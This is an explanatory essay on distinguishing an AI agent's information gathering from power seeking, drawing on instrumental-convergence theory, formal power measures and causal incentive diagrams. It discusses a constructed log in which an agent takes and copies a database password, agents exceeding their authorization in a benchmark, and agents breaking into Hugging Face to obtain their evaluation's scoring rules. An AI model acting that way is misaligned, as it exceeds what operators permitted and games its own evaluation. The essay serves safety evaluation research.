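# Telling information gathering apart from power seeking in an AI agent's observed actions

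## The problem and the terms needed to state it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Developers and outside researchers test agents for power seeking, which means acting to gain or keep resources, access or influence. Evaluators usually count such actions as power seeking only when they go beyond what the assigned task needs. Power seeking can look very much like information gathering, which means acting to reduce uncertainty about the world. For example, an agent working on an unfamiliar computer has to explore it first, and may find passwords that would give it more access.

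Here is a constructed example. An operator gives an agent access to a company server with the instruction "The billing service keeps failing. Find out why and fix it." The log, which is the record of the agent's actions and their results, begins like this:

```
1  list the directories /srv, /etc and /home     -> 41 entries
2  read /etc/billing/config                      -> settings, with a password

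for the billing database
3  log in to the database with that password     -> login succeeds
4  copy the password into the agent's own notes  -> saved
```

A careful engineer or an intruder might do all of this, for different reasons. The engineer lists directories because she does not know where the service keeps its files, and reads the configuration because a wrong setting is a common cause of failure. She tries the password because the service will crash if it cannot reach its database, and notes it down so she won't have to look for it again. The intruder lists directories as reconnaissance, reads the configuration because it is a likely place to find a password, logs in to confirm that the password works, and keeps a copy to preserve access after the job is over. An agent could also have both kinds of motive, reading the file to diagnose the fault and keeping the copy because a database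 login might be useful later.

Line 4 looks the most suspicious because the agent copies a configuration file that it can reread at any time. Being able to reread the file also means that the copy adds almost nothing to the agent's current access. The copy matters only if the notes outlast the session or someone later locks the file.

### Effect, motive and permission

Evaluators often confuse three questions about a log like this one: what an action achieved, what it was for, and whether the agent was allowed to take it. Each question needs different evidence. The effect of line 3 is that the agent now holds a login it knows works, and the log alone is almost enough to establish this. The motive, meaning the goal that explains why the agent took the action, does not appear in the log, so an evaluator has to infer it. Permission depends on what the operator said or plainly implied. "Fix it"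 surely covers reading the service's configuration, but whether it covers logging in to the database is arguable.

The effect of an agent's action can differ greatly from its motive. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's system variables and leaked live passwords. The leak was serious, but a search for the missing settings would adequately explain why the assistant read the variables.

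Whether an agent had permission to act is a separate question from whether it was gathering information or seeking power. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. The benchmark judges completion and authorisation separately, so a run can pass one and fail the other. In one example, the user lets the agent diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account, then reports the correct fix. The sandbox deliberately leaves such actions technically possible, on the principle that being able to delete a file does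 not give the agent permission to delete it. Similarly, being able to read a file that contains a password does not give the agent permission to read it.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. On matched tasks, they did so about as often when the forbidden action caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), so an evaluator who looked only for harm would have missed many cases. Zhang and colleagues found more overstepping under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in the environment (17.6%). This is consistent with agents overreaching to get a job done, but none of these figures measures motive, because the judges established only whether a listed action took place.

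Mistaking information gathering for power seeking does harm, and so does the reverse. Exploration makes up much of the early work on any unfamiliar task, so a rule that treats it as power seeking will flag many harmless runs. Suppose that 20 runs in 1,000 contain real power seeking, and that a detector catches all 20 but also flags a tenth of the others. It raises 118 flags, of which 98 are false, and people soon stop reading them. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) found in *SysAdmin* that the language models they used to judge logs too readily flagged excessive actions as power seeking.

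The opposite error is to excuse the acquisition of power as curiosity. A database password gives an agent access to the database, whatever the agent wanted it for. An agent seeking information may also overstep its limits to get it. According to METR, an independent evaluator, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 seem to have been mainly after the scoring rules of their own evaluation.

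### Agents, observations and beliefs

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A language model alone fits this description poorly, but it fits better when a surrounding program lets it make a plan, carries out the steps and feeds the results back to it.

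An agent's policy is the rule that takes everything it has observed so far and gives its next action, or a probability for each possible next action. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, scores what the agent does with a number called a reward and adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. The trained agent may pursue something other than reward. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve something else. If the agent in the constructed log wants the billing service to run, finding the fault is an instrumental goal. Keeping a login might be another, in case the service fails again.

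How much information an agent needs depends on what it can see. A chess program has full observation: the whole position is in front of it. The agent on the server has partial observation, because most of the machine's state is out of sight until it runs a command. Theorists describe such an agent by its belief state, the probabilities it assigns to the ways the world might be. When an action leaves the underlying facts alone and returns an observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each possible state *s*:

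new b(s) = P(o | s) × b(s) ÷ (the sum of P(o | s′) × b(s′) over all possible states s′)

Suppose that before line 3 the agent assigns a probability of 50% to a wrong password, 30% to a full disk and 20% to a bug in the latest release. The login would fail with a wrong password and succeed in the other two cases. After it succeeds, the probability of a wrong password drops to zero, that of a full disk rises to 60% and that of a bug rises to 40%. The login leaves the billing service as broken as before, but brings the agent closer to fixing it. With full observation, the agent would have had nothing to learn from the login, which would then need some other explanation.

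Few real agents keep an explicit table of probabilities, so the belief state is a way of modelling them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) treats planning similarly. It describes an agentic planner as a system that uses a model of how the world works to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. The system's inner workings need only be close enough to this description to justify using it to predict the system's behaviour. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that it is easy to tell whether a given system plans this way.

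The evaluator is also a partial observer and can apply Bayes' rule to motives instead of faults. A line in the log should shift the evaluator's belief only to the extent that it is more likely under one motive than under another. Lines 1 to 3 of the constructed log are almost equally likely whether the agent is gathering information or seeking power, so they do little to distinguish the two.

### Actions that help an agent think

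Cognitive scientists found a version of this problem in people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, built a program that follows the standard theory of skilled play. It first works out where a piece should go and then makes only the moves needed to put it there. But human players rotated pieces more than the placements required, even though the pieces fell one square every fifth of a second or less. Sometimes a player moved a piece left and then straight back.

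On the standard theory, these moves are wasted. Kirsh and Maglio concluded that many of them were epistemic actions, which are physical actions whose primary function is to improve the player's thinking by reducing the memory it requires, the number of mental steps or the chance of error. Pragmatic actions have the primary function of bringing the agent closer to its physical goal. Moving a piece out and back leaves the board unchanged, but the player may have learned something worth more than the lost time. To represent this, they proposed that models of planning should track the agent's informational state as well as the physical one, which is close to what a belief state does.

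The category is broader than information gathering. It includes scouting unfamiliar terrain before choosing a campsite, but also leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder, which tells the owner nothing new. On the innocent reading of line 4 of the constructed log, the agent likewise already knows the password and copies it so that it doesn't have to remember it. An evaluator who excused only actions that reduced the agent's uncertainty would therefore misjudge some ordinary note-taking.

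Actions are also easier to classify in Tetris than on a server. Every move in Tetris takes a piece nearer to its final position or further from it, so a move with no pragmatic use is easy to spot, and the extra rotations helped the player only by making thinking easier. On a server, logging in to a database can both inform the agent and equip it. The distinction also depends on an action's *primary function*, so applying it to line 3 requires a view about what the login was for, which is the question in dispute.

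### Why different goals produce the same actions

Much of the concern about power seeking rests on the idea that an agent can seek power without having a power-hungry goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007, published 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

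These lists include information alongside resources. Bostrom places it under cognitive enhancement, since an agent that knows more tends to make better decisions. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) links it to self-improvement, because a system that can alter itself has reason to study itself in detail first. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) derives an "exploration drive" from the search for resources. He treats gathering information as a kind of acquisition and expects systems to do it by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors, and some of these methods are crimes.

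Bostrom adds that an agent does not always have reason to gather information, which is useful to an evaluator. The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before choosing than if it doesn't. In the standard models this value is never negative, but it is zero when the information could not change any decision. An agent may also prefer to stay ignorant if learning takes too much time or effort, or if good advice is at hand. So if nothing in /home could affect the repair of the billing service, listing it was worth nothing to the repair. The agent may have had another goal, but it may equally have been searching clumsily, without knowing in advance what it would find.

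Tarsney, who treats resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power, defends a core of the thesis but doubts how much it predicts when nothing is known about an agent's final goals. The evidence was for a long time mostly conceptual. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public empirical example of misaligned power seeking. Even if the thesis is true, it makes an agent's goals hard to infer from its actions. If agents with very different final goals would all collect passwords, an evaluator who sees one collect a password learns little about which goal it has.

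Carlsmith defines the behaviour of most concern, misaligned power seeking, as "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Suppose a flaw in an electricity grid controller's objectives leads it to supply one town and neglect another. The controller is misaligned and may do great harm, but it is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan the supply better, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid.

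This definition requires both motive and permission to be considered, so an action's effect alone can never satisfy it. Azarm and colleagues use a definition that is easier to apply to a log. They count attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task needs, and their judges flag this excess whether or not the agent's written reasoning reveals any intent. A clumsy search and a deliberate one can therefore receive the same label.

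Carlsmith loosely defines power as the sort of thing that many agents with different aims would find useful in their environment. A working database password fits that definition, and a map of the server's directories fits it to a lesser degree. Carlsmith's own examples of power seeking include gaining unauthorised "sources of information".

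## Where formal definitions of power place information

Formal definitions of power give more precise answers than Carlsmith's loose one, but their answers conflict. Under the best-known definition, a map of the server's directories adds nothing to an agent's power. Under a more recent one, an agent can gain power by learning where things are, and by a natural measure this knowledge can add more power than a key does.

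### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads from each state. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The optimal value V\*(s) is the most reward that any policy can expect to collect from state s onwards, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. V\* measures how well the agent could do at one goal, so Turner and colleagues average it over many:

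POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay in its current state or move permanently to one neighboring state will pick the state with the higher reward, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

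These figures depend on which goals are averaged. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for a result that holds whatever goals one starts from, and they get it from a symmetry.

Suppose an agent is at a fork, with a room on each side and no way back. The right-hand room contains a copy of everything in the left-hand one, plus something more. If a reward function makes it better to go left, then swapping the rewards of each state on the left and its counterpart on the right makes it better to go right, because the agent can do there whatever it would have done on the left. Each reward function that favours left is therefore paired with one that favours right. Optimal policies "tend" to keep options open in the sense that, of all the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the states, at least as many favour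 right as favour left.

The main theorem extends the argument to an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless run. Such an agent cares only about its possible destinations, which are the states or cycles of states that it can keep visiting forever. Suppose that one collection of destinations contains a copy of another, and that neither overlaps with the remaining destinations. Then at least as many ways of assigning rewards send optimal policies to the larger collection as to the smaller. Shutdown is a single destination, so optimal policies tend to avoid it when there are several others. In the game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the final screen, while a living player can reach thousands of destinations. An optimal policy would keep the player alive under most reward functions over the game's states, although few of these functions resemble the real score.

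The action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which going north leads to POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to only 2/3, yet northeast is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER is an average, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference from counts of reward functions to predictions of behaviour. An agent acts on the values it has, so one that values being shut down above everything else will shut itself down, however many rearrangements of those values would have kept it running. Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how the modeller defines the states. One example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave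 and in which it only counts sheep. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that optimal policies tend to enter Dreamland. Either designers can stop agents from resisting shutdown by offering them this harmless alternative, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, which would make the number of states a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad leans towards the second answer.

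Thorstad's objection seems right as a warning to evaluators, because a real agent's goals aren't chosen at random. Turner and colleagues themselves point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems from optimal agents to many decision procedures that people can retarget by changing their parameters. This helps answer the complaint that no real agent is optimal, but it doesn't help much with Thorstad's, since the extended results still count parameter settings without establishing which ones training will produce. At most, the theorems support a starting expectation about an agent whose goals are completely unknown.

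### An environment with nothing to learn

In all of these results, the agent can see which state it is in, and POWER measures what it could achieve with the best possible policy, whether or not it could find that policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to odd conclusions. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win.

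Passwords raise the same problem. An agent at a login prompt can type any string, including the password, so by this measure it could log in before reading any files. Reading the password in line 2 of the constructed log therefore adds nothing to its POWER. Listing the directories adds nothing either, because it doesn't change the server. An evaluator who took POWER literally would classify all pure information gathering as harmless, including the theft of a password, and would become concerned only when the agent used it.

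In an appendix, Turner and colleagues fix this by replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows of. In their example, the agent first goes left or right. On the left it can easily reach two end states. On the right it can easily reach one, and it can reach two more only by finding the single action that leads to each among an astronomically large number of others, like guessing a password. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easy end states, and to 5/6 once it also knows the two hidden actions.

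What an agent knows also changes which direction gives it more power. An agent that hasn't found the hidden actions can choose the better of two end states by going left (2/3), but can reach only one by going right (1/2). Once it has found them, it can choose the best of three by going right (3/4). So an evaluator who knows about a system's hidden actions can misjudge which moves would increase the power of an agent that doesn't.

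A more general repair is to include the agent's belief state in the state. Before the server agent reads the configuration file, it spreads its belief over a vast number of possible passwords, and afterwards it puts nearly all of that belief on one. The state has therefore changed, although the server hasn't. Because the agent can now do better at many goals, reading the file raises its average attainable value and so counts as gaining power.

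The symmetry argument doesn't automatically extend to partially observed environments, which Turner and colleagues leave to future work. It relies on being free to swap rewards between any two states. But an uncertain agent's expected reward is an average over the situations it thinks possible, so swapping the rewards of two belief states changes the rewards of others.

### Power as a range of lotteries

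Tarsney's definition has room for information from the start. The agent faces a decision tree, in which its own choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. A strategy settles what the agent will do at every choice it might face. It therefore also settles a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. Tarsney identifies the agent's power at any point with the set of lotteries it can bring about from there, and compares two situations in two main ways:

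- **Inclusion:** one situation gives more power than another if the agent can bring about every lottery available in the other, and at least one more.
- **Interiority:** one situation gives more power than another if every lottery available in the other lies strictly inside its own set. From any of those lotteries, the agent could then shift a little probability towards whatever it prefers.

To find out whether agents would seek power in these senses, Tarsney imagines an agent with randomly generated goals. The assumptions about its utilities are weak: every assignment of utilities to outcomes is possible and as likely as its rearrangements, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Given a choice between two situations, the agent is more likely than not to choose the one with more power by inclusion, and almost certain to choose the one with more power by interiority. Tarsney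 also proves weaker results for versions that allow outcomes to be relabelled. If one set contains a relabelled copy of another, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller. If the copy lies strictly inside, the agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose the larger.

Now suppose that the agent can look at some evidence, free of charge, before it acts. Whatever it could have done without looking, it can still do by ignoring what it sees. Looking therefore removes no lottery from the set, and it adds some if the evidence lets the agent fit its action to the facts in a new way. Tarsney links this to Good's theorem, a result from 1966 that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. The proof comes down to one inequality, where P(o) is the probability of observation o and EU(a | o) is the expected utility of action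 a once the agent has seen o:

the sum over o of P(o) × [the largest EU(a | o) over all a] ≥ the largest over all a of [the sum over o of P(o) × EU(a | o)]

An agent that can pick the best action for each observation gets at least as much expected utility as one that has to pick a single action for all of them. The difference in expected utility is the value of information.

In the billing server example, before line 3, the agent thought the fault was a wrong password with probability 50%, a full disk with 30% and a bug with 20%. Suppose it has time for only one repair before the next billing run. Without a test, its best plan is to repair the password, which works half the time. If it tests the password first by trying to log in, the login fails half the time, and repairing the password is then certain to work. The other half of the time the login succeeds, and clearing the disk then works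 with probability 60%. The test therefore raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, to 80%. An agent that wanted only to fix the service would have a strong reason to log in.

On Tarsney's definition, gathering information is a way of gaining power. An evaluator who adopts it can't treat the two as alternatives, because any free observation that widens what the agent could bring about both gathers information and increases the agent's power.

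In a smaller example, outcomes A and B are behind two closed doors, and the agent doesn't know which is where. It may open one door. It could also get either a free look behind the doors or a key to a third door, which it knows hides outcome C. The utilities of A, B and C are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent knows these utilities, but an observer doesn't.

| Help | What the agent can bring about | Average attainable value |
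|---|---|---|
| None | an even chance of A or B | 1/2 |
| Free look | A for certain, B for certain, or any mixture | 2/3 |
| Key | C for certain, an even chance of A or B, or any mixture of these | 31/48, about 0.65 |
| Look and key | any lottery over A, B and C | 3/4 |

With the look, the agent takes the better of A and B, so it averages 2/3, the mean of the larger of two uniform numbers. With the key, it takes the better of C and a blind choice between A and B. The blind choice is worth m, the mean of A's and B's utilities. For a given m, the larger of m and a uniform number averages (1 + m²) ÷ 2. The average of m² is 7/24, so the agent averages 31/48 with the key.

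So the look raises average attainable value slightly more than the key does, although the key opens a door and the look changes nothing in the world. This ranking doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. Averaged over all six ways of assigning any three utilities to A, B and C, the look's advantage is a sixth of the smaller gap between neighbouring utilities, which is never negative. Someone who considers the key power and the look merely information therefore needs a reason other than how much each one raises attainable value.

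Inclusion doesn't rank the look against the key, because the look can never produce C and the key can never guarantee A. Tarsney's other relations don't rank them either. Yet a random agent with uniform utilities would choose the look over the key two times in three, since it would want the key only if C were its favourite. Average attainable value reflects this preference.

Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can rank every pair of situations and always predict which one random agents would choose. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. In one situation, it can rule out any one outcome, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/3. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and each of the rest then has 1/6. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first situation, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes,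 rather than having a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which situation gives more power therefore depends on which type of agent is more common, and we can't determine that if we know nothing about agents' goals.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world where power is always limited and gaining it always requires giving something up. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Few agents that encounter a login prompt have such a chance.

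### Valuable to have, rational to pursue

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that some definitions of power make it true by definition that power is valuable, which makes the claim uninteresting. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without any downside, it is of course useful, but birthday candles with no downside would never make an agent worse off either. Tarsney quotes this objection and accepts that the results on inclusion and interiority are elementary, but replies that they also have implications for risk. Whatever its goals, an agent offered more power in the sense of interiority will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to get it. This is a substantive prediction, but it applies only where the relation holds, and Tarsney grants that real choices rarely satisfy it because most close off some possibilities while opening others.

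The drawbacks of getting information matter more for interpreting a log. Gallow separates what would be valuable to *have* from what it would be rational to *pursue*. A billion dollars would help with most people's projects, but few people try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and probably fail. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and improve itself. More options can also be a burden, because they take longer to consider. Good's theorem doesn't show that information is always worth pursuing either, since it covers only free information, and on a server every command takes time and some leave traces.

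Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave it more choices later. But those choices may or may not come with more resources or influence, so this tendency isn't the same as a bias towards acquiring power in any ordinary sense.

Thorstad similarly divides the instrumental convergence thesis into the claim that certain things would help with many goals and the claim that many agents will pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the rest for one. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. The same could hold for an agent that would find a password useful but also cares about staying within its instructions. POWER and Tarsney's relations can therefore help an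 evaluator judge how much power an action gave the agent, but they can't establish whether gaining power was the agent's motive.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) points out that Bostrom's version of the argument relies on an account of what it means for resources or information to promote an agent's goals. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous form of the thesis. For example, suppose an agent is exploring files to make a repair, and that promoting the repair means making it more likely. Reading a log file makes the repair more likely than doing nothing would, but perhaps less likely than reading a more relevant file would have. Whether the agent's search promoted the repair depends on which comparison the evaluator uses, and nothing about the agent or the file determines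 which one is correct.

### Diagrams that separate learning from control

Some formal tools do distinguish information gathering from power seeking, by separating what an agent would gain from knowing a particular thing from what it would gain from changing it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which each node is a variable and each arrow means that one variable affects another. One node is the agent's decision, and one or more are utility nodes, which the agent tries to maximize. An arrow into the decision means that the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

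Everitt and colleagues define two properties of a variable X:

- **Value of information:** X has it if the agent's best attainable expected utility is higher when it sees X before deciding than when it doesn't.
- **Instrumental control incentive:** X has it if the agent's influence on X makes a difference to its utility.

The test for control uses a hypothetical. Let the agent act as it normally would, but let X take the value it would have had under some other decision d. If expected utility changes, given what the agent has observed, then the agent's influence on X matters to it. In symbols, with U for total utility and X_d for the value X would have under d:

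E[U with X set to X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

There is an incentive to control X if this holds for every optimal policy.

Both properties can be tested using only the diagram. An instrumental control incentive on X is possible exactly when arrows lead from the decision to X and on to a utility node. To test for value of information, one adds an arrow from X to the decision. X can then be worth knowing exactly when it still carries information about a utility node that the decision affects, beyond what the agent's decision and other observations provide. Everitt and colleagues prove that these tests find every case that the shape of the diagram alone can settle.

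Their main example for control is a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to maximise clicks:

```
user's original opinions     ->  model of the user's opinions
user's original opinions     ->  user's influenced opinions
model of the user's opinions ->  posts to show (decision)
posts to show                ->  user's influenced opinions
posts to show                ->  clicks (utility)
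user's influenced opinions   ->  clicks (utility)
```

The user's original opinions are worth knowing because they affect what the user will click on, and the system's model of them may be imperfect. But the system has no incentive to control them, as no arrow leads from its decision to those opinions. It may have an incentive to shape the user's influenced opinions, because the posts change those opinions and the opinions affect the clicks. For example, it might show emotional posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

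Everitt and colleagues also use the diagram to propose a repair, which is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to utility, and with it the incentive to manipulate the user. The system still has reason to learn what the user likes. Tarsney's definition would count both better knowledge of the user and influence over the user as power, which would make this redesign harder to describe.

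The definition also excludes side effects. An agent has no instrumental control incentive on a variable that has no path to utility, even if every optimal policy changes that variable. The coding assistant that leaked passwords while looking for its settings may be an example, because publishing the passwords did not help with the code review.

Exploration on a server is harder to fit into this scheme. Everitt and colleagues define value of information only for variables that the decision doesn't affect, because otherwise the diagram would contain a loop. Whether the password is correct qualifies, since that was fixed before the agent acted, but the login doesn't, because the agent causes it. An agent that explores controls what it will see later, so its information gathering appears in the diagram as a kind of control.

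*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two reasons an agent might want to influence a variable. Its example is a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, using the step count from a fitness tracker. Updating the tracker's firmware would be useful because more accurate step counts would lead to better recommendations. Making the person exercise more would be useful because exercise improves fitness. In the paper's diagram, the firmware affects fitness only through the system's own decision, while exercise affects fitness without passing through that decision. The paper calls the first reason an incentive for information and the second an incentive for direct control.

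This earlier framework also counts variables that the agent cannot change. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, argue that it therefore overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy, which is why the 2021 definition requires a path from the decision. It is still useful to ask whether influence works through the agent's later choices or bypasses them.

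The database login in the constructed log can serve both information and control. With a live session, the agent can query the billing records, learn what is wrong and choose a better repair. This path to utility runs through the agent's next decision, so it is an incentive for information. The agent can also use the session to change records or reset the service directly, which is an incentive for control. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that the two incentives aren't mutually exclusive, since one variable can affect utility along several paths. A read-only login would keep the path through the agent's next decision and remove most of the direct path. With an ordinary login, the diagram can show that both incentives are possible but not which one motivated the agent.

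The diagram also cannot show which incentive is stronger. The tests depend on the diagram's shape and not on the size of any effect, so a weak incentive to control something looks the same as a strong one. Drawing the diagram requires knowing what causes what, and Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such diagrams struggle with causal relationships that change over time. They also assume a single decision, although a longer sequence can sometimes be reduced to one by fixing in advance what the agent will do later.

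The most serious limit for an evaluator is that the utility node has to be in the diagram before the analysis starts. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper illustrates this with the dispute about admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men but had also applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both base admission partly on an applicant's choice of department. One wants to put the right number of students in each department. The other secretly wants fewer women, and uses the choice of department as a clue to an applicant's gender. Gender affects admission along the same path at both universities, but only the second has a reason to infer it. Someone who designs a machine learning system knows its training objective and can draw the right diagram. Everitt and colleagues concede that an outsider may be unable to find out a university's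 true objective. An evaluator who has only a log is also an outsider, and has to guess the agent's goal before a diagram can show what the agent had reason to learn or control.

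## How an agent rewarded only for learning behaves

An evaluator might attribute to an agent the goal of learning for its own sake. Few deployed agents are assigned that goal, but reinforcement learning researchers have trained agents on nothing else, and theorists have worked out what an ideal one would do. Agents motivated only by curiosity do protect themselves and collect keys, so seeing either action in a log doesn't show that an agent has some other motive.

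### Rewards for novelty and surprise

Reinforcement learning makes little progress on a task where random actions almost never earn a reward. Designers deal with this by adding an exploration bonus i to the task's own reward e:

total reward = e + i

If they set e to zero, the agent can gain only by exploring.

The simplest bonuses depend on how often the agent has visited a state. With n(s) for the number of visits to state s, a typical bonus is:

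i = 1 ÷ √n(s)

The agent earns 1 for its first visit to a state, 1/2 for its fourth and 1/10 for its hundredth. This works in a small maze, but on a server the changing clock alone makes almost every state new. Some designers therefore use pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar a state is from its similarity to earlier ones.

Other bonuses reward surprise. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained two neural networks alongside the agent. One looks at the situation before and after an action and works out which action the agent took. In doing so, it learns to summarise each situation s as a list of numbers φ(s), called its features. The other network predicts the next features from the current ones and the chosen action. The bonus is proportional to its squared error, where η sets the scale:

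i = (η ÷ 2) × ‖predicted φ(next state) − actual φ(next state)‖²

As the predictions improve, familiar places pay less and the agent has to look elsewhere.

Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to capture only what the agent can control and what can affect it, not things like leaves moving in a breeze. The features only need to identify the agent's own actions, so the network isn't trained to record the leaves. This kind of curiosity already leans towards control. The agent gets the most reward from effects of its actions that it can't yet predict, so it would tend to tamper with things as well as look at them.

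### The noisy television

An observation can surprise an agent without teaching it anything. An agent rewarded for prediction error could watch random static on a television forever, because no amount of watching makes the next frame predictable. On a server, it could likewise read from the random number generator over and over.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues built this thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Their maze had nine rooms and a single reward at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal after long training. Pathak and colleagues' features didn't solve the problem, because the agent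 itself was now changing the picture.

A second paper from the same year separates four causes of prediction error. The agent may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the predictor may lack information or be too simple, or training may fail to find a good predictor. Only the first is a reason to explore. The paper, Burda, Edwards and colleagues' *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), removes the second and third by changing what the agent has to predict. It takes a neural network f with random, fixed settings and trains another network g to reproduce its output on each observation x:

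i = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The outputs of f are arbitrary but fixed for each observation, and g gets better at matching them on kinds of observation it has seen often. A large error therefore suggests that g has rarely seen observations of that kind.

The difference was clear in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has to find keys and avoid traps for long stretches between rewards. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next observation ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last move at random, so near the doorway the agent could never predict which room it would be in next. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for an agent using random network distillation and 4,753 for an average human player. In 2018, random network distillation was the first method to beat average human play on the game without demonstrations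 or access to the game's internal state.

Information gain deals with noise more directly, by rewarding changes in belief. If H(b) is the uncertainty in a belief state b, measured in bits, the expected gain from an action is:

information gain = H(b) − the sum over o of P(o) × H(b after observing o)

H(b) = −(the sum over s of b(s) × log₂ b(s))

In the billing example, the agent's initial belief of 50% wrong password, 30% full disk and 20% bug has an uncertainty of 1.49 bits. A failed login would leave 0 bits, and a successful one would leave 0.97. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the login provides an average information gain of 1 bit. Reading a random byte from the server brings 8 bits of surprise but no information gain, because it doesn't change the agent's beliefs about anything else. The disadvantage of information gain is that it requires an explicit belief state, and Burda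 and colleagues found that bonuses based on information gain were hard to scale up.

### Bonuses in language-model training

Developers of language models now use bonuses based on the same ideas to keep a model trying different solutions while it trains on problems with checkable answers. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many such methods. Some reward the model for remaining uncertain about what to write. Others adapt older bonuses to favour outcomes the model has rarely reached, use random network distillation to detect unfamiliar solutions, or score how much a solution differs in meaning from others.

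According to *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), the older methods didn't carry over easily to language models because visit counts are unsuited to very large sets of choices, and prediction-based bonuses need extra networks that become cumbersome at a language model's scale. The paper instead measures novelty with the model's own internal representations.

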